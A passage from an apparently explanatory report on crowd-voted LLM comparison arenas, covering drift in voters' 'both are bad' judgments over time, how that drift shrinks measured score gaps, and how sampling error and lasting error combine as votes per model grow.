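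For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years. The share of decisive votes fell by 1.62 points a month, while the share of ordinary ties hardly changed. The trend remained after Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, subject and several measures of prompt difficulty, but they could not rule out every change in the prompts because they did not have the texts.

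Among voters active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter's record, so a changing population of voters does not fully explain the trend. Voters who arrived later were also harsher on their first vote. The researchers identified voters by network address, so one record may contain votes from several people.

Voters' preferences between the two answers were steadier. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. The 95% interval for the total change ran from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points, so the gap between two close models could still have shifted by up to about 13 Arena points. The share was less stable in 2023, when it fell by 4 to 6 percentage points between May and December.

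Votes from 2024 are fairly safe for deciding which model is better, but less safe for measuring its lead. Suppose the share of votes that pick a winner falls from 70% to 56%, while the stronger model keeps winning 66.5% of them. If each remaining vote counts as half a win for each model, the stronger model's win rate falls from 61.6% to 59.2%. Its lead shrinks from 82 Arena points to 65, although voters who pick a winner favor it as often as before.

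Combining old votes on one pair with new votes on others would exaggerate the first pair's lead relative to the others. Counting only decisive votes avoids this but shrinks the sample. An arena can also keep some unchanged models on the site and use their results to measure the change in voters' standards. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly changes from other models' pairs and subtracted them, the average rise in "both are bad" votes for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

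Neither correction works if the model has changed. Of the 129 names in the Arena data, 23 could refer to different versions over time. Old votes on those names may be about a model that no longer exists. The mix of prompts may also have changed since those votes were cast, as in the earlier example of a retired model.

### Where more votes stop helping

The total error in a comparison has a part that shrinks with votes and a part that stays. If the two are unrelated, their variances add:

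total error = √(sampling error² + lasting error²)

For two closely matched models with n votes each in a well-connected arena, the sampling error in their score gap is about 491/√n Arena points. The error that more votes do not remove depends on what the reader wants to know. It could be close to zero if the reader only wants to know what this arena's voters prefer today. Jha's results suggest an error of roughly 15 Arena points when predicting what another group would prefer, which corresponds to a typical shift of 2.6 percentage points between two average win rates if six models are about equally strong.

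The table compares this lasting error with a smaller one of 5 points, which might apply to a reader whose preferences are closer to the voters'. All figures are standard errors in Arena points.

| Votes per model | Sampling error | Total with 5 points of lasting error | Total with 15 points of lasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 51.3 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 28.8 | 32.1 |
| 1,000 | 15.5 | 16.3 | 21.6 |
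| 3,000 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 17.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 15.1 |

With a lasting error of 15 points, the sampling error equals the lasting error at about 1,070 votes per model. By 4,300 votes, the sampling error is half the lasting error, and the total error is only 12% above its minimum. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 votes per model reduces the total error by less than 5%. With a lasting error of 5 points, the sampling error doesn't fall to that level until about 9,600 votes per model, so extra votes remain useful for much longer.

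Ordinary confidence intervals leave out the error that more votes do not remove. At 100,000 votes per model, the published margin of error on a lead would be about 3 points, but the margin for predicting another group's preference would be about 30. More votes from the voters sampled could therefore not show that a 20-point lead would hold in the other group.

Votes from additional groups can reduce the lasting error if the reader cares about the average preference across many such groups. Suppose each group has its own independent lasting error of 15 points, so that votes from one group alone can never bring the total error below 15. Collecting 4,000 votes per model from one group gives a total error of about 17 points, while collecting 1,000 per model from each of four groups gives about 11.
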